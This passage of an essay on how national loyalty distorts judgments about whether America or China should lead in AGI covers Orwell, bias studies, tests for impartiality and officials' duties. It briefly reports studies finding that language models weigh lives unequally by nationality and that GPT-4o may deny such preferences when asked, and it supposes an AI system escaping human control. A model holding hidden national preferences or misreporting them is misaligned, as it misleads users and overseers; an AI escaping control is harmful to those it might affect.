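William Callahan, a scholar of international relations, objected in *Chinese Visions of World Order* (2008) that Zhao's scheme would replace one hegemony with another by updating the hierarchy of imperial China. In the historical version, the emperor was at the centre, and other peoples ranked lower the further they were from him. Because Zhao's system would include the whole world, people who would rather not join could not stay out. Somebody would also have to decide what is good for the whole world, and in a system built on Chinese ideas and precedents, that would probably be China.

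Zhao could answer that his principle names no country and that anyone might run the institution. An American could say the same of liberal rules. Both principles are general, but a particular country would probably manage each system, and each side's supporters seem much more alert to the other side's manager than to their own. Zhao is a philosopher and doesn't speak for the Chinese government, but the government's Global AI Governance Initiative makes a similar appeal on behalf of all countries.

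Carr's method is hard to confine to the claims of leading powers. If every moral claim disguises somebody's interest, so does the complaint that the leading power is a hypocrite. Carr himself was so alert to the self-interest of satisfied powers that he was too easy on Germany, a dissatisfied one. The first edition of his book spoke well of the 1938 Munich agreement, which gave part of Czechoslovakia to Hitler, and he removed the passage after the war.

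### Loyalty to another country

Orwell (1945), in *Notes on Nationalism*, explains why people who dislike their own government are also prone to these distortions. He uses "nationalism" for the habit of identifying with a nation or another unit and recognising no duty except to advance its interests. The unit can be a church, a class or someone else's country. He calls this habit "power-hunger tempered by self-deception" and contrasts it with patriotism, by which he means devotion to a way of life that one doesn't want to force on others.

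Orwell thought most English intellectuals were embarrassed to love England but still wanted a fatherland, and that many had found one in the Soviet Union. He said this "transferred nationalism" allowed them to be sillier and more dishonest than they could have been about a country they knew. G. K. Chesterton opposed British imperialism and believed in democracy, but he idealised the Latin countries, never criticised French or Italian conquests, and admired Mussolini. He would have jeered at anyone who wrote about Britain the way he wrote about France.

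Something similar can happen in the argument about AGI. An American who is disgusted with her government may know China mainly from videos of fast trains, and a Chinese exile may know America mainly as the place that let him in. Both have given up loyalty to their own country, which feels like becoming impartial, but they may have become loyal to the other country instead.

Orwell also describes negative nationalism, in which people want their own side, or some hated power, to lose. The Blog of the APA's *What Is Patriotism?* (2024) argues that assuming one's own nation is in the wrong is no sounder than assuming it is in the right. So being hard on one's own country doesn't show impartiality.

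Orwell's evidence is anecdotal, and some of his diagnoses are impossible to check, such as his claim that certain pacifists secretly admire cruelty. He admits that he has exaggerated. He also thinks some causes really are better than others, so he doesn't conclude that all preferences are suspect. But one of his anecdotes is close to an experiment. The liberal newspaper *News Chronicle* printed photographs of Russians hanged by Germans as an example of barbarity. A year or two later it printed, with approval, nearly identical photographs of Germans hanged by Russians.

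### The same act by two countries

The newspaper might have argued that the hangings were different acts, even though the photographs looked alike, if the hanged Germans had murdered civilians and the hanged Russians hadn't. The psychologists who later studied such judgments also had to deal with the possibility that acts that looked alike were different.

In the early 1960s Stuart Oskamp asked American university students to judge similar or identical actions by the United States and the Soviet Union, and found that they applied a double standard. Oskamp and Hartry (1968), in *A factor-analytic study of the double standard in attitudes*, then studied how 320 first-year students felt about 50 actions that both countries had recently taken, using factor analysis to find groups of actions that the students tended to judge alike. Warlike or hostile acts formed the first group for both countries.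 Each country also had three smaller groups, which hardly overlapped with the other country's. The students seem to have thought that some of the same acts were different kinds of act when the other side did them, rather than just marking the Soviet Union down by a fixed amount.

That isn't necessarily bias. When a country puts missiles near another's border, whether it plans to attack matters, so a student who had good reason to think the Soviet government was more aggressive could reasonably judge its missiles more harshly. Nobody knows what the right ratings were, so we can't tell from the gap between the two sets how much of it came from loyalty and how much from evidence.

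Comparing Americans with outsiders helps separate loyalty from other causes. *U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions* (1992) reports a replication with American and French-Canadian students that used some of Oskamp's statements and some newer ones. Both groups applied a double standard, but the Americans' was stronger. Gender, education and party made little difference. French Canadians presumably weren't loyal to the United States, so the part of the double standard they shared with the Americans needs another explanation, such as evidence, similar news coverage or Canada's place in the Western alliance. Loyalty could best explain the additional part found among Americans. Soviet students would have made an even better comparison because, if loyalty was at work, their double standard should have favored the Soviet Union.

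### How much did your country contribute?

Zaromb, Liu and colleagues used a more direct measure in *We Made History*, asking 6,185 students in 35 countries what contribution the country they lived in had made to world history, from 0 to 100 per cent. The American average was 30 per cent, the Malaysian 39, the Swiss 11 and the Russian 61. Warren (2020), in *Why do we overestimate the importance of the country we live in?*, gives the British figure as 55. The 35 averages add up to 1,156 per cent, or about 33 per country. Even if these countries had made all of world history between them, the average should have been under 3.

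*National narcissism and proportion estimation in surveys* gives several reasons to doubt that the survey shows students everywhere are in love with their countries. The question was deliberately vague, and students may not have thought of it as dividing up a fixed total. The survey had no "don't know" option, so someone with no idea still had to pick a number. People are generally bad at estimating percentages. There is no true figure to compare the answers with. Russia, Britain and India came out highest, and all three probably did contribute more than Switzerland.

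Americans make the same mistake about their home states, which inspire much less devotion than countries do. *Collective Narcissism* (2018) reports that they exaggerate their state's part in American history, even after answering questions about the history of the whole country. It attributes this to a combination of ego protection, easier recall of local events and poor statistical reasoning. Only the first has much to do with loyalty. A schoolchild in Ohio who has spent a year studying the state's history will think of Ohio first, however she feels about it.

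A later survey, published in 2019 by Henry Roediger and colleagues, asked people in eight Allied and three Axis countries about an event with a clearer outcome, the Second World War. Orwell had used a similar question, which great ally did most to defeat Germany, as an example of one that nobody could discuss honestly. He thought anyone who cared enough to work out the answer would pick a side first and look for arguments afterwards.

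Newser's *History Is Tainted by 'National Narcissism'* reports that people in eight Allied countries claimed shares of the Second World War effort that added up to about 300 per cent. Germans claimed 64 per cent of the Axis effort, Japanese 47 and Italians 29. But most people in the Allied countries gave their own country a significantly lower figure when researchers asked them to consider all eight Allies. This suggests that much of the overestimate came from not thinking about the other Allies. Loyalty may be one reason people overlooked them, but if it were the whole explanation, a reminder shouldn't have lowered the figures so much.

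The Russians still claimed 64 per cent. Roediger says that they may be right, at least about the war in Europe, since the Soviet Union lost an estimated 14 per cent of its population. So a belief held out of national pride can still be correct. Similarly, if an American prefers that America lead in AGI out of loyalty, her confidence is no reason to believe her, but her loyalty doesn't show that China would be better.

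The survey also has one of the few results here on Chinese respondents. PsyPost's *Study finds people overestimate their own country's contribution to World War II* (2019) reports that people in all nine other countries, including China, broadly shared the American view of who won the war. This surprised Roediger, because China had been the Soviet Union's ally for years afterwards. Loyalty to America can't explain the agreement, but American films and books might, because they have reached nearly everywhere and mostly tell the story from the American side. An American who tests her opinion by asking foreigners therefore can't tell from their agreement alone whether they reached the same view independently or got it from those films and books.

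### Offers from the other side

Enmity can also change how people judge an agreement that would benefit both sides. In 1986 Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area about a plan for large cuts in nuclear weapons, and varied who they said had proposed it. When they attributed it to President Reagan, 90 per cent thought the plan was even-handed or favoured the United States. The figure was 80 per cent when they attributed it to a group of unspecified analysts, and 44 per cent when they attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Psychologists call this effect reactive devaluation.

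Part of this drop may be sensible. A rival is more likely than a friend to propose self-serving terms, and a pedestrian can't search an arms treaty for traps, so the author's name is useful evidence. But it can also mislead her badly. Ifat Maoz and colleagues (2002) showed Israeli Jews a peace plan that the Israeli government had written. Participants liked the plan less when the researchers said it came from the Palestinians, although it can't have contained a Palestinian trap.

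When it comes to AGI, this is probably the most damaging of the biases. A person can overrate her country's part in history without hurting anybody. But if Americans think less of a proposal for mutual inspections because China made it, and Chinese officials think less of the same proposal when it comes from the United States, the two countries could fail to agree on terms that both would have accepted from a neutral country. Each would then have a little more evidence that the other didn't want a deal.

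### Do AI models have national leanings?

People who distrust their own judgment may now ask an AI system, which has no nationality. But a language model learns from text that people wrote, so it could have absorbed their leanings or acquired others.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such leanings indirectly. They gave a model two descriptions of the world, such as different numbers of people from different countries being saved from a terminal illness, and had it name the one it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". They repeated each comparison, swapped the order and recorded how often the model chose each option. Then they looked for scores that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome's value varies around an average *μ* with variance *σ*², and the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

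Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

where Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If the gap is as large as the square root in the denominator, the chance is 84 per cent.

To compare countries, researchers fitted a curve for each one, so that saving *N* lives has the value *a* ln(*N*) + *b*. The exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same value as a given number in another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that newer ones have since replaced, about ten American lives matched one Japanese life. Lives in China scored above lives in the United States, and lives in Pakistan scored higher still. *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, by Arctotherium, repeats the full ranking, which runs from Nigerians at the top to Americans at the bottom, with a factor of roughly 20 between them. When asked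 directly, GPT-4o may deny any such preference.

These results are the opposite of home-country loyalty, since an American company made the model. They also depend heavily on the method. Because the curves are logarithmic, small differences in score become large ratios. If *a* is 1 for both countries, a gap of 2.3 between their values of *b* means that one life in one country counts as much as ten in the other, and a gap of 0.5 means that it counts as much as fewer than two. The logarithm also implies that going from 100 lives saved to 1,000 is worth no more than going from 10 to 100, though it saves ten times as many additional people. Nobody weighing lives one by one would judge like that, so it is doubtful whether the scores measure the worth of a life.

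The wording of the question matters just as much. A critic who reran the experiment thought the model might be treating the options as two pieces of news and choosing the more welcome one. He rewrote the question so that each option also stated who would die. The number of American lives the model treated as equal to one Japanese life then fell from 6.2 to 1.7, and the ratio between Nigerians and Americans fell from nearly 12 to about 2. The three countries stayed in the same order, but most of the gap between them disappeared.

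Mazeika replied that the team had meant the options to be read as news, against an ordinary background, and that a different question could reasonably get different answers. He also said that letting a model reason before it answers brings the exchange rates much closer to 1. A commenter on *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* took this to mean that the effect disappears, but Mazeika didn't claim that. Other researchers have found that adding or removing a neutral option on a rating scale can greatly change a model's apparent cultural preferences, and choosing an answer in a test is also different from deciding whom to rescue.

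Two other studies from 2025 are closer to the choice between America and China. In *Source Framing Triggers Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models mostly gave similar ratings when the statements had no named author. When the researchers attributed the statements to a Chinese person, agreement with the statements fell in all four models, especially the one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This looks like reactive devaluation, except that a Chinese model showed it too. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues tested models on foreign policy crises and found that they often recommended less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. That could be a bias, or it could reflect how often each country has intervened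 abroad.

Language models' known national leanings don't all favor the same country. GPT-4o ranked American lives below Chinese ones, while other models treated a statement as less credible when they identified its author as Chinese. Consulting several models is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences become more alike as the models get larger, probably because they learn from much of the same text. If five models prefer the same country, their agreement may be much weaker evidence than five independent opinions.

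## Tests for telling impartial judgment from disguised patriotism

A person can't find out whether she is biased just by asking herself, because a biased judgment feels the same as a fair one. In a passage of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) reproduced in AdamSmithWorks' *TMS Reading Guide*, Adam Smith says that we can judge our own motives only by viewing them "as at a certain distance from us", through other people's eyes. He called the fair onlooker we imagine for this purpose the impartial spectator.

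Six tests can give a person some of that distance. If she fails one, she knows which part of her reasoning to check, though passing all six wouldn't prove that she is impartial.

### Exchange the countries' names

In the swap test, you return to a judgment you have made about two countries, exchange their names, keep the facts the same, and judge again. If your verdict on the same facts changes, you were relying on the names.

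*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a June 2026 post by a citizen of an American ally, applies this test to the common charge that the Chinese government already uses AI in authoritarian ways, so nobody should trust it with anything more powerful. The author rewrote the charge to say that the White House uses AI to fight illegal wars, hack governments and companies around the world, and strengthen the American military, and that it has also tried to harm an American company that raised safety concerns. The author considers all of this accurate. Someone who thinks the Chinese version settles the matter but the American version needs context has failed the test.

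That doesn't make the two governments equally bad, since one may do much more of these things than the other. But an impartial judge still has to treat the evidence about them in the same way. The author had meant to predict how each government would extend its present conduct with AI. An early draft covered the persecution of the Uyghurs and imagined the United States automatically imposing sanctions on people for their opinions, as an extension of its sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court. The author dropped this part because it was hard to say which predictions were reasonable. The swap test doesn't settle which predictions are reasonable either, but it rules out predicting one government's future from its worst acts and the other's from its ordinary conduct.

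Swapping the countries' names can mislead you if you treat different acts as the same. In the comments, the author compares a Chinese model that won't discuss the Tiananmen Square protests with American models that won't explain how to make methamphetamine. In both cases a company has trained a model to withhold something it knows. But the Chinese company is hiding what a government did to its own citizens, while the American companies are keeping people from making a dangerous drug. Before swapping the names, it helps to describe what each act is for and whom it protects.

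You can also swap too much between the countries. If China gets America's courts, newspapers and history along with its name, you are comparing America with itself, and you will pass the test however biased you are. It's also hard to forget which country is which, so psychologists show each version to different people. You could do the same with a few friends.

### The famine and the coups

The disagreement in ScienceMon's thread over whether a government's intentions matter shows how the swap test works. It began when one participant cited China's treatment of the Uyghurs. Another answered with the American role in toppling Patrice Lumumba in Congo and elected leaders in Iran and Guatemala, but granted that it was hard to imagine anything worse than the Great Leap Forward.

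David Manheim agreed about the effects but thought intentions matter when using the past to predict the future. The Great Leap Forward was a mistake, so he didn't consider it a reasonable basis for predicting future abuse. Elsewhere in the thread, he tentatively said that even gigantic mistakes made with good intentions are "far less bad" than policies that cynically benefit one group at the expense of others. His examples of such policies were segregation and most of American foreign policy in South America.

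Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that great harm is evidence of more to come whether a government caused it by accident or on purpose, and that he cared only about the harm. Manheim granted that the famine was some evidence and that outcomes are what matter in the end, but he asked whether governments don't make fewer mistakes as they gain understanding and capacity.

Neither principle mentions a country, and nothing in the exchange suggests that either man was arguing out of loyalty to one. To see what each principle commits them to, suppose that an American government had caused a famine that killed tens of millions while sincerely trying to enrich its people, and that China had toppled three foreign governments for its own advantage.

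Manheim would then have to say that the famine was a poor guide to what America would do in future. He would also have to judge intentions by the same standard in both countries. Some of the American officials who backed the coup in Guatemala probably believed that they were saving the country from Soviet tyranny, so if sincerity excuses Mao's planners, it partly excuses those officials too. A mistake can also stop being innocent. In 1959 Mao's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward. Mao dismissed him, and the famine went on. If an American president had done the same during a famine, few people would still call the famine an honest mistake.

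Nanda would have to count all the harm America did unintentionally. He would judge the wars in Vietnam and Iraq by the harm they did, however well Americans meant, and he would count foreign victims the same as American ones. The coups in Iran and Guatemala took place in 1953 and 1954, and Lumumba was ousted in 1960, during the Great Leap Forward, so he could not include the famine but leave out the coups as too long ago. His principle may still count more heavily against China because the famine killed so many people, but he would have to judge America just as harshly if it had caused the famine.

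So both men could pass the swap test and still disagree about how to predict what governments will do. Manheim is probably right that understanding makes mistakes rarer, but capacity also makes them bigger. If AGI made a government's disasters ten times rarer and a hundred times larger, the expected harm would be ten times greater, which favours Nanda's position. But intentions do help to explain why a disaster happened, and knowing why helps us decide what to look for now. Officials hid the famine because they were afraid to report bad news, so we would want to find out whether Chinese officials are still afraid to.

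Another participant said that nothing the United States had done domestically was as bad as the Great Leap Forward, except perhaps slavery. Comparing only what governments do at home leaves out the coups the United States backed abroad, even though the limit sounds neutral. Anyone who proposes it should ask whether they would still do so if China had done its worst abroad and America its worst at home.

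### Fix the weights first

A person who has written down her criteria before looking at the countries can still get the answer she wants by adjusting how much each one counts, so she needs to write down the weights beforehand too. This example uses made-up scores out of ten for two countries on three criteria.

| | Country A | Country B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary welfare | 6 | 8 | 40% | 50% |
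| Freedom to dissent | 8 | 2 | 30% | 20% |
| Treatment of outsiders | 4 | 6 | 30% | 30% |

A beats B by 6.0 to 5.6 with the first weights, but B beats A by 6.2 to 5.8 with the second. The second set differs only in moving ten percentage points from dissent to welfare, and a reasonable person could defend either set.

A judge can test for disguised patriotism by choosing the criteria and weights, giving a copy to somebody else, and only then scoring the countries. The judge may change the weights afterwards, because thinking about real countries can teach them what matters, but they should record each change and the reason for it. The changes are cause for concern if they nearly always help the judge's own country, or if they began when it fell behind.

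The weakness is that people already know about the United States and China when they choose the weights. An American who gives half the weight to free speech knows which country will benefit. One remedy is to let someone who leans towards the rival choose the weights while you do the scoring, and then trade places. If your country wins both times, your choice of weights probably didn't decide the result. If each country wins when its supporter chooses the weights, you have at least learned that you disagree about values and not about the countries.

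### Would your support move?

In the redirection test, you imagine that a third country, such as Canada, has come to meet your criteria better than your own country does, and then that your own country has come to meet them much worse. Support based on the criteria should move in response, so if yours stays where it is and you find yourself thinking of new criteria, you were probably supporting the country itself.

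Some of the reasons people give in public already show how they would do on this test. *China Derangement Syndrome*, a 2026 forum post, collects several. Alec Stapp, who runs a Washington think tank, wants free and open societies to be able to defend themselves. Being free and open isn't tied to one country, so someone who holds this view should be just as pleased if a free and open Japan took the lead. The investor Marc Andreessen wants to ensure that a darker Chinese vision doesn't displace "our way of life". The word "our" makes this reason agent-relative, and a Chinese investor could use the same sentence with the countries reversed.

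Sam Altman asks whether the United States and its allies will build an AI that spreads its benefits and opens access to it, or whether authoritarians will use AI to expand their power. Access and avoiding tyranny are criteria that could apply to any country, but he already assumes which countries meet them. Chinese firms have done a lot for access by releasing models that anyone can download. A person who cares about access should give China some credit for this, even if she thinks avoiding tyranny matters far more. She fails the test if she stops mentioning access once it counts in China's favor.

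A commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* does better. They concede that a superintelligence controlled by the CCP may be no worse than one nationalised by the current American administration, but expect the next administration to be less bad. Their preference has therefore changed with the American government.

Saying you would switch to favoring another country is much easier than doing it, so it helps to name in advance the evidence that would change your mind. For example, you might reconsider if an American president ignored a Supreme Court ruling or if China allowed independent newspapers. It also helps to check that another country could meet your criteria. Only one country can ever fit "the country that wrote the First Amendment," so that criterion is just another way of naming America.

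People can have reasons other than loyalty to keep supporting a country. One bad year may be weak evidence about it, and abandoning a project halfway can do harm. But these reasons apply to any country, so an impartial judge would be equally slow to give up on a foreign one.

### How lucky is it that the best country is yours?

In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Gregory Lewis imagines a man called Oliver who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she is mainly interested in human welfare, Oliver replies that giving to the opera is best for that too.

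Eleanor has reason to be suspicious, even though things that are good in one way are often good in another. Fast runners, for example, tend to throw far. But the best runner is rarely the best thrower, partly because training for one event takes time from the other, and partly because of luck. Even if one thing is best for the arts, many others are nearly as good, and one of those will probably be better for welfare.

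One can apply the convergence test to countries by estimating how likely it was, before looking at any evidence, that the country you love would also be the best one for humanity to have in the lead. If every country were a candidate, the chance would be about 1 in 200. But only the United States and China seem close to AGI, and Lewis notes that convergence is less surprising when there are fewer options. With two candidates, an unbiased American would have roughly an even chance of finding her own country better. So an American's preference for America isn't suspicious in itself.

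An American's conclusion that an American victory would be best is more suspicious if she narrowed the options herself. Besides victory by America or a rival, the options include an international project, a coalition with shared control, and waiting until AI is safer. If all five were equally likely to be best, an American victory would have only a one in five chance.

A finding that one option is best in every respect is also suspicious. Lewis gives the example of people who say that a vegan diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste. Suppose an American finds her country ahead on all six criteria for comparing countries. If each criterion were a separate coin toss, that would happen by luck one time in 64.

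The criteria aren't really separate, though, and one cause can explain wins on several of them. A commenter on Lewis's essay defends vegans by arguing that animals evolved to survive, not to be food, which explains both why raising them for meat is inefficient and why it makes them suffer. But the commenter admits that this doesn't show that vegan food is healthier or tastier. Similarly, a free press could explain why a country is better both at tolerating dissent and at noticing when an AI project is going wrong, but not why it would share its wealth with Peru. If no single cause explains all your country's wins, the ones left unexplained are worth rechecking.

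Lewis suggests watching for conclusions that stay the same when the reasons for them change. Suppose a woman supported American power when she was at school because America was her country. At university she decided that everyone counts equally, and later she came to believe that most of the people who matter live in the far future. If she still supports American power just as strongly, and has found a new argument for it each time, she may be choosing arguments to fit her conclusion. Another commenter adds that someone who discovered that the opera was best for human welfare would be astonished. Similarly, a person should be at least a little surprised to find that her own country is best for humanity on every count.

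The test applies differently to people who chose their country. An engineer who emigrated to America because she admired its freedoms chose it by criteria like these, so it is no coincidence that she both loves it and thinks its success would be good for the world. An unlikely result can still be true, and a careful comparison of the countries is much better evidence than the odds you started with.

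### Ask a distant judge

Smith thought national quarrels were especially bad for our judgment. Neutral nations are the only impartial spectators, but they are so far away that they are "almost quite out of sight". Our fellow citizens are nearby and share our hostility, and we please them most by offending the enemy. Smith says people treat a man who refuses to take unfair advantage of another country as a fool who doesn't understand his business.

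Adam Smith advised people with private troubles to spend time with strangers, who indulge us less than our friends do. Similarly, you can show your argument about a national question to well-informed people from several other countries, including the rival, and ask each to mark the first step they reject. It's best to choose these judges before you know what they think. If people from Brazil, Kenya and China all reject the same step, and only your compatriots accept it, the step probably depends on something you and your compatriots take for granted.

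*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* raises a good question: what would life be like for a non-citizen in a world transformed by Chinese AGI, and in one transformed by American AGI? To answer it, an American has to imagine her own country as a foreigner would experience it.

Good judges may also improve the question. One participant in ScienceMon's thread grew up in Hong Kong, attended English-speaking schools, lived briefly on the mainland and now lives mostly in Britain. The participant had friends and relatives on both sides of the Hong Kong protests of 2014 and 2019–20. Rather than pick a winner, the participant wanted to know which American party and which Chinese faction would be in power, and whether the AI would obey a constitution or a few individuals. An American comparing "America" with "China" could learn from this that she was comparing the wrong things.

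However, a judge who is far away may know little about either country. One non-American in a related discussion said that visiting the United States had substantially changed their impression of it, although they came from an allied country full of American culture. Judges from other countries also have their own allies, grievances and fears.

People in China may not be free to say which country's success would be better for humanity. After someone on the EA Forum suggested that China might be a better steward of global safety than the United States, another user asked whether people in China could suggest the reverse on a Chinese forum. If they can't, the fact that few of them do is weak evidence of what they think. They may also be answering a different question. One forum user reported, from limited experience, that people in China were usually confused about what policy a country could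 have other than putting itself first. When such a person says that China should win, they may only mean that they are Chinese and hope it does, just as plenty of Americans do when they say the same about America.

### Have you ever ruled against your own country?

One test starts with a list of the last ten disputes between a person's country and others on which that person took a firm view, such as trade cases, treaties and wars. The person then counts how often they concluded that their own country should give something up.

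One test is to count how often you side with your own country in its disputes with others. If you always do, either your country has an excellent record or you have been favouring it. If it deserved to win half of its disputes, a fair judge would side with it in ten out of ten only about once in a thousand times. If it deserved to win 80 per cent of them, she would do so about 11 per cent of the time. You could defend a perfect score by saying that your country is usually right, but that belief is part of what you are testing.

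Some concessions are too easy to count as evidence of impartiality. An American loses almost nothing by regretting slavery or the 1953 coup in Iran, and she may enjoy criticising a president from the party she opposes. It is stronger evidence if she accepts something that would disadvantage America now, such as foreign inspectors in its laboratories or a slower pace of research that lets China catch up a little.

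Ruling against your own side can also harm you personally. Smith observed that in times of bitter division, the few people who keep their judgment lose the trust of both parties because they are honest. You might therefore ask whether you have ever said something about your country that your friends didn't want to hear. If your friends dislike your country, you can please them by criticising it, so a better question is when you last defended it to them.

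*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* describes how its author began by feeling strongly that China shouldn't win and ended up much more ambivalent. As a citizen of an American ally, the author would still probably be happier with an American victory, but can see why much of the world would feel differently. A person can keep a preference like this and still be impartial, as long as she doesn't use it as evidence.

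### OscarD's question about himself

OscarD opened his essay by asking whether he supports the United States because of his own circumstances. He has more American than Chinese friends and has spent more time in the United States than in China, and Australia is culturally closer to the United States. The redirection and convergence tests can help answer his question.

He does fairly well on the redirection test. He wants a society in which people can discover that their values are wrong, and he rates Taiwan much higher on this than mainland China, so he values this openness in a society with a Chinese heritage too. He also thinks it would be great if more people in China worked on AI safety and on new moral ideas, which someone who just wanted America to beat China would have less reason to welcome.

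OscarD does less well on the question of whether his judgment would change if America got worse. When a commenter asked whether the United States would stay democratic, he agreed that the risk was very real but kept his conclusion, and he didn't say how bad things would have to get before he changed it. This is an omission rather than a sign of bias, and he could fix it by saying what evidence would change his mind.

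The convergence test gives a more mixed result. There are only two candidates, so it isn't much of a coincidence that he prefers the one he knows better. He also doesn't claim that the United States is better in every respect. He calls the effect of an AI lead on the risk of war "murky", and he grants that a centralised Chinese project might suffer less from companies racing each other. In a footnote, he qualifies his claim that moral progress comes from the West by pointing out that the Soviet Union was arguably ahead on some aspects of equality between men and women. People who start with a conclusion and then look for reasons to support it tend to leave such points out.

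But one of his reasons is that the moral theories he agrees with are more common in the West, where he learned them. This reason was almost certain to favour the West, so it tells us very little, and he should drop it and see whether the others are enough. His claim that people in liberal societies are freer to take up strange ideas is better evidence, because it could have turned out to be false.

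OscarD also has more reason to recheck his recommendations than the parts of his essay where he concedes something to China. He works in AI governance, and he concluded that his field should probably do nothing new and was right to focus on denying China computing power. Lewis would be suspicious of an open inquiry that ended there. The conclusion may still be right, since others in the field may have thought carefully about the question before he did.

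So the answer to his question is perhaps "partly". His circumstances may have influenced which arguments occurred to him and which he found natural. But the argument from free institutions doesn't depend on who his friends are, so someone with no American friends could accept it.

### Three mistakes to avoid

People who have learned about these biases sometimes reject a belief because of where it came from, but patriots and others with an interest in a belief are sometimes right. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how a set of ideas became popular in Washington, including that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance. It connects these ideas with technology leaders, investors and foundations, some of whom stood to profit from a race. Their financial interest is a good reason to check the ideas, but it doesn't show that they are false.

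Lewis compares the situation to hearing a Christian apologist argue that God exists. It would be unwise to judge the apologist's arguments as if she had chosen them at random, because she has probably left out the best opposing arguments. Her arguments therefore deserve less weight, but usually not zero.

An invented example shows roughly how much possible patriotic bias weakens an opinion as evidence. Suppose that the United States and China are equally likely to be the better winner. Half of the Americans in the debate say "America" whatever the evidence, while the other half judge honestly and are right 70 per cent of the time. If you knew that an American was one of the honest ones, her saying "America" would raise the chance that America is better from 50 to 70 per cent. If you don't know which half she belongs to, it still raises the chance to about 57 per cent, so her possible bias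 doesn't turn her opinion into evidence for China. If she gives you an argument that you can check for yourself, her nationality no longer matters much.

An American can therefore be both impartial and correct in concluding that America should lead. She may also know things about her country that foreigners don't. This knowledge can be hard to distinguish from loyalty, but Lewis suggests looking at the order in which people studied the countries. If people who studied China first reach the same conclusion as people who studied America first, knowledge is the more likely explanation.

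Another mistake is to treat the two sides as equal in order to look fair. An impartial referee applies the same rules to both teams but doesn't try to give them equal numbers of penalties. Saying that both governments "have their problems" with free speech hides an enormous difference in what their citizens can safely publish. Saying only that both have made mistakes abroad would also hide a difference, this time to America's benefit. If the evidence makes it 65 per cent likely that an American lead would be better, an estimate of 50 per cent is as far off as an estimate of 80.

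Finally, some people favour the rival to prove that they are independent. In the example with the invented numbers, an American who says "China" must be one of the honest judges, so there is a 70 per cent chance that she's right. People tend to notice this and give extra credit to anyone who argues against their own side, which gives others a reason to do it for the credit. Suppose that 40 per cent of the Americans always say "America", 20 per cent always say "China" to show their independence, and the other 40 per cent judge honestly. The chance that an American who says "China" is right then falls to 60 per cent.

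This temptation is hard to notice because a surprising conclusion feels like a sign of independent thought. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* says that Victor Shih's point about the CCP's jealousy of its own power reversed the conventional wisdom. That made the point interesting, but the author still had to check whether Chinese officials would report a dangerous AI system. The author expected them to keep quiet, wondered whether this expectation was "jingoistic", and looked for evidence. The Chinese state had punished people for speaking out about real problems in quite a few cases, so the author kept the unflattering view of China.

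## What to do with the judgment as a citizen, official, researcher or funder

Suppose four Americans have worked through the whole question and have all concluded that an American lead in AI would be somewhat better for humanity than a Chinese one, but not worth a reckless race. Ellen negotiates with China for the American government. Rosa, the nurse in Ohio, has a vote. Ida builds AI systems, and Walter makes grants with other people's money at a foundation. They have different powers and have made different promises, so they shouldn't all do the same thing.

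### What an office requires and what it can't permit

Ellen may put American interests first when she negotiates, and the argument for this doesn't assume that Americans matter more:

1. The public gives an official powers that no private person has, such as making commitments in the country's name.
2. It gives her these powers so that she will look after its interests, and she accepts them on those terms.
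3. Voters can hold the government responsible only if officials use their powers for that purpose and not for private plans.
4. So an official owes her own public a priority that she wouldn't owe it as a private person.

Her Chinese counterpart has taken on a similar job, though the argument is weaker for him because Chinese voters can't remove his superiors.

If Ellen came to believe that the world would be safer with a smaller American lead, she still shouldn't negotiate badly on purpose. Whether to shrink that lead isn't her decision, and an official who was wrong about it would feel just as sure. She can tell her superiors that a treaty with inspections is worth a large concession, and resign if she can't in good conscience carry out their policy.

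Holding office doesn't give anyone the right to seriously wrong outsiders, because the public can't hand over a right it doesn't have. Rosa may not endanger a farmer in Peru to make herself richer, and 340 million Americans acting together may not do so either, so they can't give Ellen permission to do it for them. Governments do tax and imprison people, which no private person may do. But those people live under the government's laws and protection and, in a democracy, have some say in both, while the farmer has no such relationship with the US government.

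In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum discusses Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI and later beheaded him for the Revolution. Sanson could say that an executioner's job is to execute whomever the courts condemn. Applbaum argues that a job can't by itself make an otherwise wrong act permissible. So Ellen may bargain hard over chips and demand to inspect Chinese laboratories, but if an American AI system escapes human control, her job doesn't entitle her to hide the escape from the countries the system might harm.

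Rosa has more freedom than Ellen because she can vote for a policy that is best for the world even if it leaves Americans somewhat worse off, whereas Ellen can only recommend it. Voters arguably hold a kind of office too, since they help to govern one another, and that gives Rosa a reason to take other Americans' interests seriously. But voters decide what officials may do, and if they also considered only the national interest, nobody in the system would have to consider the farmer. Rosa's mistakes also do less damage than an official's, because millions of other people can outvote her.

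### Three physicists and the atomic bomb

Three physicists at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, held different views about which country should have the bomb and acted on them differently.

#### Joseph Rotblat left

Joseph Rotblat, a Pole, came to Los Alamos with the British team early in 1944. According to Digital Commonwealth's record of an interview, he believed the Allies needed the bomb to deter Hitler from using one.

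In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, Joseph Rotblat recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany, and he felt this betrayed an ally.

But Rotblat stayed for another eight months. Jeremy Bernstein, who corresponded with him, writes in The New York Review of Books that he left because of news about Germany. Late in 1944, an American intelligence team found evidence in Strasbourg that the Germans had no large-scale bomb project. When James Chadwick, who led the British team, passed on the news, Rotblat asked to go home.

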